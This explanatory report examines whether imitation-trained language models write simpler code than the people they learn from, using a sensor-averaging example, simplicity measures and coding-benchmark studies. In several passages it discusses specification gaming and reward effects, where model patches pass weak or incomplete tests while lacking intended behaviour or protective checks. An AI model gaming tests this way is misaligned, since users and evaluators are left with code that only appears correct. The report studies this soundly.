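# When a trained model prefers simpler solutions than its demonstrators: alignment or drift

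## How a model learns from demonstrations

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a very large amount of existing writing, including computer code and mathematics, adjusting it until it assigns high probabilities to the pieces that people wrote. This process is called imitation training, and the people who wrote the text are the model's demonstrators.

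A model that imitates well should write the way its demonstrators do, but sometimes its output is shorter or plainer than theirs. For example, it may write a program without some of the usual checks, a proof by the most standard route, or a summary without the qualifications. Evidence is needed to tell whether this happens systematically, and whether it is a problem depends on what was left out. In this report, the departure counts as *alignment* if the demonstrators would endorse it once they knew what the model had left out and why, and as *drift* if the model leaves things out regardless of whether they mattered.

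### One function, written two ways

Suppose many programmers get the same small job, which is to write a function that averages a list of sensor readings. The sensor records -999 whenever a measurement is missing. Some of the programmers filter that value out first:

```python
def average(readings):
    valid = [r for r in readings if r != -999]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

Others write the mean and stop there:

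```python
def average(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

Both functions return 12 on the list [10, 12, 14]. On [10, -999, 14], the first still returns 12, but the second, the one-line mean, returns -325. A model trained on all of these programmers' answers is then given the same task, and it writes the one-line mean.

The programmers are invented, but real instruments do use -999 to mark bad data. Vaisala's *Missing data and special cases*, a page of the user guide to an instrument that measures clouds, says that most variables take this value when something has gone wrong. DataONE's *Identify missing values and define missing value codes*, a guide for people who manage environmental data, says more generally that many instruments add such codes automatically and that somebody has to deal with them before analysis.

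Language models do mishandle values like this. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about clean tables and then about the same tables with planted faults, including placeholder entries such as -1 or 9999. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write and run code, got every clean-table question right. With placeholders and other plainly bad values in the table, it got 54.7%, even though it was instructed to watch for them. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested newer, freely downloadable models on preparing survey data. It also traced much of the lost accuracy to the coding of missing values, and some of the errors were "silent" ones in variables that looked plausible. Neither study compares models with programmers doing the same job, so they show that the mistake is realistic but not that models make it more often than people do.

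The model's shorter function could be an improvement, a loss, or a way of passing the tests. If an earlier program already removes the -999s, the filter does nothing and a reviewer would gladly delete it. If the readings come straight from the sensor, the filter is a *protective step*, meaning a part of the solution that changes nothing in ordinary cases but prevents failure in rare ones. If the only test input is [10, 12, 14], the one-line mean passes whether or not the filter matters to the programmers.

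### Copying the demonstrators

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A training example consists of a task $x$ and a demonstrator's answer, whose tokens are $y_1$ to $y_n$. At each position the model gives a probability to the token that the demonstrator actually wrote, given the task and the answer so far. The *cross-entropy loss* adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

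$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The model receives a penalty for every token in the demonstrations. The lower the probability the model gave that token, the larger the penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a token at probability 1, 0.51 at probability 0.6 and 4.61 at probability 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the total penalty over the whole collection.

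*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models. Developers use it at least twice, first in pretraining on a large, general collection of text, and then in supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of tasks paired with answers worth copying.

The two sensor functions first differ at the token after the line `def average(readings):`, which is either `valid` or `return`. If 60 out of 100 programmers wrote `return`, a model minimizes its average loss at that point by giving `return` a probability of 0.6 and `valid` 0.4, for a loss of 0.67. A model that strongly favors the short function, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, has an average loss of 1.85, because its loss is 4.61 for each of the 40 programmers who wrote the filtering version.

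The same holds in general. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with unlimited data and the freedom to fit any pattern reproduces the average of its demonstrators' distributions when it minimises cross-entropy. Perfect imitation would therefore keep the ratio at 60 short functions for every 40 that filter. The loss itself does not reward brevity, but real models have limited data and flexibility, so other effects may shift the proportions.

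It contains no bonus for correctness either. A programmer who forgot about -999 counts for exactly as much as one who remembered.

The demonstrators are not always people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic (computer-generated) text alongside prose, code and mathematics in a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens. An older model may have written or reworked some of what a new model imitates, so the new model's solutions may be simpler than its demonstrators' but not simpler than people's, or the reverse.

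### Sampling temperature

A trained model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a program uses these probabilities to choose one token after another. The *sampling temperature* controls how strongly that choice favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the model in the example would return the one-line mean in about 60 runs out of 100. Lower temperatures increase the chance of choosing the likelier token. At zero, the program always chooses the most probable token, so every run returns the one-line mean.

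At a temperature of zero, the filter never appears in the output, although 40% of the demonstrators wrote it and the model still gives it a probability of 0.4. This happens because most demonstrators left it out, not because it makes the function longer. If 60 programmers had included the filter and 40 had left it out, the model would have returned the longer function every time at this temperature.

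AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature available to customers who use that Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud service. A customer who gets the one-line mean on every attempt therefore can't explain it by having chosen a low temperature, and has to look at what happened in training.

### What the tests leave out

A *specification* is whatever people judge a solution against. It can be the written task, a set of tests, or a formal statement that a computer can check. For the sensor function, it might be just the sentence "average these readings" and the list [10, 12, 14] with its expected answer.

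Tests can try only a finite number of inputs, and the person who sets a task usually cares about many more. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch for each report, and 85.0% of the reports counted as resolved because their patches passed tests the model had never seen. Automated auditors then wrote new tests for the accepted patches. A new test counted only if the model's patch failed it and the project's own fix passed. The resolved share fell to 58.2%, which means the audit rejected nearly a third of the patches that the original tests had accepted. The audit takes the project's own fix as its standard, so some of the drop may come from harmless differences, but probably not most of it.

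Tests can miss quite ordinary behaviour. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a patch to code that sorts records. The patch passed all the official tests, which used only the default ordering, but it broke sorting when a programmer explicitly specified an order.

Tests can also be too strict. In another case from the same work, the task was to make Python type hints appear in diagrams, but the tests loaded a helper function, `get_annotation`, that was not in the task description. A solution could produce the requested behaviour without that helper and still fail. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a short solution left out anything important.

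Formal specifications give better coverage, since a proof can settle every input that the specification admits. They still have to match what the author meant, and Ma and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee this when the intention exists only in ordinary language. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the formal specifications, only 56% passed an audit. The most common fault was that the specification constrained only part of the required behaviour.

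Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a solution satisfies a specification as written or tested but doesn't do what the specification's author wanted. The one-line mean might be an example, or the model might have faithfully copied what most programmers did.

### Training on scores

Developers train current systems first by imitation and then by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The demonstrators' text is no longer the target, so an answer that nobody would have written can score above a perfect copy of the best programmer's answer.

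Whether training favors the filter in the sensor function then depends on the score. If the reward is 1 for passing [10, 12, 14] and 0 otherwise, the one-line mean and the filtered version both score 1, so the reward doesn't favor the filter. If the tests also include [10, -999, 14], the one-line mean scores 0. If [10, 12, 14] is the only test but the reward is slightly lower for longer code, training will push the model to drop the filter, however many demonstrators wrote it.

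In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied how the two kinds of training affected one small model. They invented arithmetic puzzles in which symbols stood for numbers. Each puzzle involved a series of steps, and a solution could work through them forwards or backwards. Working forwards suited puzzles that asked for the result, while working backwards suited those that gave the result and asked for the starting number.

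The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,048 worked solutions, choosing at random whether each worked forwards or backwards. As expected from the loss function, the fine-tuned model also chose at random, and it solved about 80% of the puzzles. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, rewarding only a correct final answer. Accuracy rose to at least 95% on both types of puzzle, mainly because the model now matched the method to the puzzle. Models fine-tuned on only one of the two methods levelled off at roughly 50% to 60% on the harder puzzles. Reinforcement learning had selected among the demonstrated methods, and the researchers saw no new ones appear.

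In a further run, 90% of the reinforcement-learning puzzles were the kind that suits working forwards, and the share of forward solutions rose to match. Anybody who saw only the finished model working on that mix of puzzles would have seen a strong preference for one method and might have blamed the demonstrators, who had used the two equally. This was a toy task on a small model, and neither method was meant to be the simpler one, so the experiment didn't test for a preference for brevity. It does show that a model can come to favour one method after imitation has finished.

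Commercial systems go through the same two stages and often more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single model is then trained to match the specialists' probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls this sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and matching the standard recipe. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5.5 partly on material from human trainers, and that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

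A system like these could write a one-line mean for several reasons. Most programmers may have written it that way, or the user may have asked for short code. In later training, the function may have been rewarded because the test list contained no -999, or because it was short. The function looks the same in every case. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could tell imitation from reinforcement because they had the model from before and after the second stage, but most people who use a finished system have only the last version.

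## What makes one solution simpler than another

The one-line mean from the sensor example looks simpler than the version that filters out -999, and it scores as simpler under most *simplicity measures*, meaning stated ways of scoring how simple a solution is. That agreement breaks down with a third version, by a programmer who wants the filter but likes to save characters:

```python
average=lambda r:sum(v:=[x for x in r if x+999])/len(v)
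```

This compressed version behaves exactly like the filtered one. `x+999` is zero only when the reading is -999, and Python treats zero as false, so the list leaves that reading out. The `:=` names the list so that `len` can use it again.

### Counting what is on the page

Characters, including spaces and line breaks, are the easiest thing to count, but counting them favors short names. Renaming `readings` to `r` cuts the one-line mean from 63 characters to 42 without changing what the code does.

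Counting tokens avoids that problem. The tokens here are Python's own units (names, numbers, operators and brackets), not the fragments of text that a language model reads, which vary from model to model. `readings` and `r` are one token each. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of count in *ProofOptimizer* for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their count ignores comments, line breaks and the length of names. They note that their method for simplifying proofs would work with any measure a computer can calculate, and they track checking time separately because some shortened proofs take longer to check.

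A statement is a complete instruction, such as an assignment or a `return`. The filtered version has three statements, counting the `def` that contains the other two. The compressed version has only one. Line counts are less stable because they depend on where the author breaks the lines, and the number of lines can differ from the number of statements in the same model-written code.

*Cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, measures branching. It treats a function as a graph, in which each node is a block of instructions and an edge joins two blocks if the second can run straight after the first. With $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, a single function scores

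$$M = E - N + 2$$

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a function, meaning the smallest number of paths that can be combined to produce all the others. In ordinary code, it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The one-line mean has no decisions, so it scores 1. The other two versions each have two decisions, whether there is another reading and whether to keep it, so each scores 3.

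| Measure | Filtered | One-line mean | Compressed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Characters | 104 | 63 | 55 |
| Python tokens | 30 | 16 | 26 |
| Statements | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The compressed version is the simplest of the three by characters and statements, but the one-line mean is the simplest by tokens and branches. The result can also depend on how a measure is implemented. For example, a tool that ignores loops and conditions inside square brackets would give all three functions a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

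### Description length

All of these counts depend on how somebody happened to write the solution. *Description length* is an attempt to get underneath that, by asking how short a description could be. Its exact form is *Kolmogorov complexity*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. For a programming language $U$ and a string $x$, it is the length of the shortest program $p$ that outputs $x$:

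$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of ten thousand alternating 0s and 1s is long but has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop prints it.

A function's description length is the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way. The filtered and compressed versions behave identically, so they have the same description length, even though the code for one is nearly twice as long as the code for the other. The compressed version is 55 characters long, so their description length is at most 55 characters. For the plain mean it is at most 30, the length of `average=lambda r:sum(r)/len(r)`.

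These figures are only upper limits, since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Importantly, the measure also applies to the behaviour rather than to the program that produces it. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) argues that a naive measure based on programs tends to be trivial or counterintuitive, largely because anyone can pad a program without changing what it does.

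The other complication is the choice of language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this can matter. For any two languages $U$ and $V$ that can each run every possible program, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Putting it in front of the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, so $c$ need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

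Suppose a laboratory uses a dialect of Python with one extra built-in function, `m`, which averages a list and skips any -999. In that dialect the filtering function is just `average=m`, which is 9 characters, while the plain mean still takes 30 in the form above, so the filtering function is now the simpler one. A programmer can turn a dialect program back into ordinary Python by adding one line that defines `m`, which takes 50 characters. The theorem holds with a constant of about 50, but the functions themselves are only 30 to 55 characters long in ordinary Python.

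The constant hardly matters for long texts. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's view that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*. The whole one-line mean, by comparison, is only 504 bits at eight bits per character. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that when one string is simpler than another in one language, it is always possible to construct a language that reverses the order. They add that the problem is worst for short strings. Most solutions to coding exercises are short strings.

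Researchers often use compressed file size as a practical substitute, but this also works badly on short texts. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tested compression among other ways of measuring the distance between proofs. The compression measures failed the very basic check of giving a distance of zero between a proof and itself.

### Moving complexity into a library

There is an even shorter way to get the plain mean:

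```python
from statistics import mean as average
```

This is 38 characters, 6 tokens and one statement, with no decisions, so it beats or ties the one-line mean on every count in the table. But those counts leave out the loops and branches in Python's `statistics` module, which converts the readings to exact fractions, adds them up, keeps track of their number types and raises its own error if the list is empty. To a lesser extent, the counts for the one-line mean also leave out work, because its loop is inside `sum`.

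Delahaye and Zenil describe this in theory, where the designer of a language "buries" a string's complexity inside the language so that it doesn't show up in the program. The laboratory's `m` is an example, and libraries do the same for everyday code.

Nikolaou compared several Lean proofs that there are infinitely many primes to measure how much a short proof can leave to a library. Euclid's argument, written out, took 211 tokens. Another proof took only 50, because it cited a library theorem that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes grows without limit. Nikolaou also counted everything in the library that each proof relied on, directly or indirectly. Euclid's proof depended on 5,435 items and the 50-token proof on 16,247. The library's proof of the cited theorem uses the fact that there are infinitely many primes, so the short proof relies on Euclid's argument and a great deal more.

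A short citation doesn't always bring in more dependencies, though. A 56-token proof that cited the library's own version of Euclid's theorem depended on only 3,667 items. The two citations are almost the same length, but one depends on more than four times as many items as the other.

A reviewer might well prefer the `statistics` version of the mean because many people have used and tested that routine. That is a good reason, but it is unrelated to the length of the line, which would be 38 characters even if the routine were broken.

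### Short, canonical or easy to follow

People also call a solution simple when they mean that it is standard. A *canonical solution* is the most standard form, and finding it requires knowing what people usually write. If 60 out of 100 programmers filter instead of writing the one-line mean, the canonical version is the longer one.

However many characters a canonical solution takes in Python, it has a short description in a code built around the demonstrators' habits. An efficient code gives common messages short codewords, and the ideal length for a message with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. In a code for the 60/40 mix, the one-line mean gets 0.74 bits and the filtered version 1.32. Reversing the proportions would swap these lengths.

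A trained model's probabilities define a code of this kind, so they are a bad way to test whether the model prefers simplicity. Output at a temperature of zero is made of the most likely tokens, so it would tend to count as simple whatever the model wrote.

Ease of reading is a separate measure of simplicity. The compressed version has the fewest characters in the table but is probably the hardest to follow, since the reader has to work out why the code adds 999 to a temperature or a cloud height. The filtered version has `!= -999` and a list called `valid`, which mostly explain its purpose. In larger programs too, a patch with fewer lines can be harder to maintain.

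Ease also depends on the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits." Someone who writes compressed Python every day might find the third version clear. To measure ease of reading, an evaluator would have to test the code on the people who will maintain it, for example by timing how long they take to find a planted mistake.

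### An old difficulty

Philosophers have had much the same problem with scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes *elegance*, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from *parsimony*, which concerns how many kinds of things must exist for the theory to be true. Improving one typically worsens the other. Before anyone had seen Neptune, astronomers could explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets by supposing that it existed. This added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of motion simple. Similarly, calling a library function makes a program's text shorter but makes the program rely on more underlying code.

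Elegance also depends on language, because a hypothesis that is complicated to state in one language may be easy in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that information theory offers a partial answer, since some measures become independent of the language in the limit. That result is little help with a two-line function, which is too short for the limit to apply.

In mathematics, David Hilbert wanted a general theory of simple proofs. He presented his problems in Paris in 1900, and the published list had 23. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found a 24th in Hilbert's notebooks and published it in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*. In that entry, probably written in 1901, Hilbert sought criteria of simplicity, or a way to prove that a given proof is the simplest. He believed that "under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof", and that in elementary geometry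 one could decide which proof is simplest by counting steps.

*Double-Negation Elimination in Some Propositional Logics* suggests that Hilbert left the problem out because "simpler" was so hard to define. That is plausible, but Thiele says the historical sources don't give a definite answer.

Counting steps has not settled which computer-generated proofs are simpler. In *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, Kinyon (2018) started from a 470-step proof that the program Prover9 had found, and repeatedly gave the program its own earlier proofs as hints. One resulting proof had 192 steps and formulas of up to 41 symbols, while another had 195 steps and formulas of up to 34 symbols. Kinyon uses step count as his working measure, which favours the 192-step proof, but he doesn't think that three fewer steps clearly make up for longer formulas, and says the answer depends on the context.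 He also notes that mathematicians tend to prefer proofs that run forwards from the assumptions over proofs by contradiction, which step count also ignores.

### Naming the measure

Suppose now that 60 of the 100 programmers write the one-line mean, 40 write the filtered version, and a model trained on their code always returns the compressed version. The model's function has 55 characters and one statement, while the programmers' functions average 79.4 characters and 2.4 statements, so the model is simpler than its demonstrators on these two measures. It is more complex when measured by tokens (26 against an average of 21.6) or cyclomatic complexity (3 against 1.8).

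Both conclusions follow from the same outputs, so "the model prefers simpler solutions" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies the measure of simplicity. The choice of measure also matters in training, because a reward for fewer characters would favour the compressed version over the one-line mean, and a reward for fewer tokens would do the opposite.

An evaluator can use more than one measure. For distances between proofs, Nikolaou recommends reporting a profile of several measures, partly because a profile is much harder to game than a single score. For the sensor function, a profile would show that the compressed version uses fewer characters but keeps the filter's branches, while the one-line mean has fewer branches because it drops the filter.

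## Whether trained models write simpler solutions than people

Whether trained models write simpler solutions than people depends on the task as well as the measure. Models tend to write much less code than the original developers when building a whole program from scratch, but when repairing an existing program they write more code, on average, than the people who fixed the same fault. Nearly all the evidence comes from finished models, so it is hard to tell whether imitation explains either result.

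### Rebuilding whole programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models write less code. It gave nine models 200 working programs with their documentation but not their source code, and asked them to write new programs that behaved the same way. The programs ranged from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The models could run the originals any number of times and use any programming language, but had no internet access. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then compared each new program's behaviour with the original's.

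To compare the code, Yang and colleagues kept only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests. The models' programs had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. 85% of the models' programs were shorter than the program they copied. The models ended 98.1% of all runs themselves, so the programs were rarely short because time had run out.

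The models wrote far fewer functions than the developers, but longer ones. These are the medians for four of the models, and the originals differ between rows because each model passed the 75% mark on different programs:

| Model | Functions, original | Functions, model | Lines per function, original | Lines per function, model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
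| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The rebuilt programs have fewer lines and files, but a maintainer who has to read one function at a time might not find them simpler.

The comparison is also seriously confounded because no model passed every test for any program. A run in the comparison could fail up to a quarter of its tests, so some of the missing code would have done things the rebuilt program fails to do. It is hard to estimate how much because, as Yang and colleagues warn, the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track the share of the program that works. On a sample of 100 programs, the tests also ran only 79.7% of the original source lines on average, so a rebuilt program could leave out whatever the other fifth does without failing a test. Tests tend not to reach protective steps like the -999 filter.

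Two other differences make the originals longer. Most of them are in Rust, Go, C or C++, while the models chose Python in 36% of runs, and Python usually needs fewer lines for the same job. The median project was 7.9 years old and had 22 contributors. Code that old may support old systems and half-abandoned features, and a person rebuilding the program from its behaviour might well leave those out too. Yang and colleagues had no human rebuilds to compare with, so nobody knows how many lines a person would have needed.

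The 15% of rebuilt programs that were longer than the originals were mostly copies of small programs. That fits what happens with smaller jobs.

### Repairing existing code

*SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. Each comes with tests and with the patch that the project's own developers wrote. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, used it to measure what they call patch bloat. They took only the model patches that passed all the tests. From these and from the developers' patches they removed newly created files, changes to tests and anything that wasn't Python. They then calculated

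$$\text{bloat ratio} = \frac{\text{characters in the model's patch}}{\text{characters in the developers' patch}}$$

The average ratio was consistently above 1 and was higher for more recently released models. The ratio was only weakly related to how many problems a model could solve. For every model, more than 15% of the accepted patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developers' patch.

An average of ratios is biased upwards. If one patch is half as long as the developers' and another is twice as long, their ratios average 1.25, even though shorter and longer patches are equally common. The 15% figure rules out a few enormous patches as the cause of the whole effect, but it doesn't show that the typical patch is longer.

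Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, found the same pattern in 28 repair systems from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Again counting only successful patches, all 28 changed more lines on average than the developers had. The median system changed 121.78% more lines (additions plus deletions) and had 43.99% higher cyclomatic complexity. Some of this excess comes from test files and scripts that the systems wrote to reproduce the fault and then left in their patches. The four systems with the largest excess in lines changed, all above 1,000%, were also the four that left such files most often. Wang and colleagues removed most of these files before measuring, so the files can't be the whole explanation.

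The size of a model's code changes depends a great deal on the software around it. Agentless, which takes the model through a simple fixed workflow, changed 17.62% more lines than the developers when used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its net addition was 16.25% smaller. SWE-agent, which lets the model explore and run commands, changed 1,009% more lines than the developers with a model also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of that was unneeded material left behind, but imitation training is a poor explanation for why one model's results would differ between two systems.

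Wang and colleagues asked two other models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge why the longer patches were longer. A patch could have several causes:

- The judges found wordy code, such as variables that the patch used only once, in about 60% of the longer patches.
- They found changes beyond what the report asked for in 50% to 65%.
- They found "overly defensive" code in 20% to 30%, and unnecessary comments or documentation in a similar share.
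- They found needless new structure in about 10%.

The judges had instructions to assume that the developers' patch was the minimal, optimal solution, so they had little room to conclude that extra code was useful. "Overly defensive" covered input checks and error handling that the developers had not written. Some of those checks may be protective steps that the developers forgot. In these cases the model added a filter that people had left out, which is the opposite of writing the one-line mean.

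A longer patch can still lack functionality, which an evaluator who looked only at length would miss. In a separate check, both judges agreed that 57% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' version, and about 20% lacked functionality that the developers had included.

### Keeping code that people delete

Some patches are long because the model keeps code that the developers removed. Suppose an averaging function filters out readings of -999, but new sensors can produce -999 as a genuine reading, so the filter now causes a bug. A developer might delete the filter, while a model might keep it and add a condition that skips it for the new sensors. Both patches pass a test on the new sensors, but the model's patch leaves a longer function.

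Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, call the model's version "Guard-and-Go". They compared five models' patches with the developers' on SWE-bench Verified. On the 197 sampled problems that all five models solved, the models' patches did not make 28.3% to 34.8% of the developers' deletions in an average problem. The models edited the right file for over 92% of the deleted lines but removed the exact line in about half of the cases. Guard-and-Go patches made up 29.0% of all passing patches, and their median size was 1.67 times that of the developers' patches. Almost all of GLM-4.6's Guard-and-Go patches were longer than the developers', but only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's were.

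A good repair may keep the old code. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore chose 34 problems in which deletion was a large part of the developers' fix, and added a check that the targeted code was gone. Four newer models passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, and 41.9% also passed the new check. The gap shows how little the original tests depended on removal, but the new check still rejects any repair that keeps the targeted code, even if the repair is good.

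The researchers also built 200 tasks that required only deletion. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79.0% correct, and the weakest got 18.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told exactly which lines to remove, it still succeeded only 80.5% of the time, because it now tended to delete too much or add something. So part of the problem is poor control over where an edit stops, and not every undeleted line is evidence of a preference for longer code.

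In a small experiment, the same team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same collection of code, but one copy also saw 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of its training tokens. That copy failed to remove all the targeted code 66.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the other, and succeeded on 13.7% of the deletion tasks, compared with 6.5%. It also deleted too much more often, by 6.2 percentage points. The researchers suspect that code training contains too few deletions. That is plausible, because a finished file contains only what its programmers kept, so a model could imitate finished files very well and still learn little about how programmers remove code.

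### Extending code over many rounds

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend their own code as the requirements grew, over 196 stages in 36 problems. They measured two things. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

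$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, and erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a CC of 16, and four functions of 16 lines with a CC of 5. The large function has a mass of 160 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

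The models' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for 473 human-written Python repositories. Both scores rose during about three quarters of the models' runs.

The repositories do different jobs from the 36 problems, so this doesn't show that people would have solved those problems more simply. The wasteful patterns are also a slightly unfair measure, because Orlanski and colleagues drew some of them from code written by models. The erosion score doesn't have that weakness, and it is consistent with the rebuilt programs in *ProgramBench*, where models also put more of the logic into fewer and longer functions, a fault that even a program with few lines can have.

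The same team tested asking for simplicity with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. The prompt cut verbosity by roughly 28% to 36% in three GPT models, but it didn't generally stop the code from getting worse at each stage, and GPT-5.5's share of fully correct stages fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Luo and colleagues saw no benefit when they compared repair systems that explicitly asked for minimal patches with systems that didn't, but the systems also differed in many other ways.

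### Short exercises

On short, self-contained problems, whether models write simpler code than people can depend on the programming language. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eleven models solve each of 200 problems from the competition site Codeforces 32 times, and compared the results with human solutions from before 2020. In C and C++, every model except Gemma-3-27B wrote code with lower cyclomatic complexity (a measure of branching) than the human code. In Python, every model's code was more complex than the human code. The averages cover all 32 attempts, so they probably include wrong answers. Even so, a general preference for fewer branches should have appeared in Python too.

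Other comparisons also give mixed results. The reference solutions to the Python tasks in *BigCodeBench* average 19.93 lines, and *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models generally wrote longer solutions. An earlier study, which Kadam (2026) quotes in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found that models' code was "shorter yet more complicated" than the canonical solutions.

### Two families of models

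Models from different companies write solutions of very different lengths, even though they all learn from large amounts of public code. This suggests that imitating human code does not have a strong and general effect on length. *Why does GPT write 5x more code than Claude?* (Fable, 2026) analysed about 30,000 Python programs that models had written for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.4's median solution was 968 lines long and Claude Opus 4.8's was about 130. Fable is one of Anthropic's models, so its descriptions of the two companies' styles need more caution than its line counts.

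Formatting explains some of the gap in line counts, because Claude models often put several statements on one line. Across the recent models of each family, GPT solutions had 3.8 times as many lines as Claude solutions but only 2.6 times as many statements. The rest comes from extra code, as GPT models typically trained many candidate predictors, wrote code to choose among them, and wrapped the risky steps in error handling, while Claude models usually picked one method. Comments don't explain the gap, as they make up less than 3% of the lines for both models.

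Much of the difference comes from reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.4's median was 292 lines with reasoning off and 968 with it on. GPT-5.5 went from 202 lines to 517 at the highest setting Fable tested. Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed, going from 102 to 129. The learned parameters are presumably the same at every setting, so the result of comparing one model with human programmers could depend on a setting the user controls.

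Claude models wrote longer solutions than OpenAI's until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, when the order reversed. The longer solutions were not reliably better. Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 0.878, with a median of 156 lines, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.776. The comparison includes no human solutions, so it can't show which family is closer to what people write. It does suggest that imitating public code has a weak influence on length compared with whatever the companies do afterwards.

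### How rewards change length

Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's output in several ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the score. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who traced much of the improvement in reward to longer answers. If the reward model scores longer answers higher even when the additions aren't useful, training will make answers longer.

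Length can creep in even when the score ignores it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same task and gives each an *advantage* $A$, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. The original version then divides by the answer's length, so that each of its $n$ tokens has a weight of

$$\frac{A}{n}$$

When the advantage is divided by the answer's length, a wrong answer with an advantage of -1 gets a weight of -0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only -0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues, whom Kadam also cites, found that this bias lengthened responses, especially incorrect ones.

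Neither team studied code quality, as Kadam notes, and a response can contain a lot of reasoning and explanation besides the program. Rewards from tests affect code more directly. Suppose that adding a 20-line fallback raises a program's chance of passing from 70% to 75%. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the fallback raises the expected reward by 0.05, and training favours it however long it is. With a penalty of 0.003 per line, the fallback adds a total penalty of 0.06, which exceeds the gain, and training favours leaving it out. Neither result depends on whether any user of the program needs the fallback.

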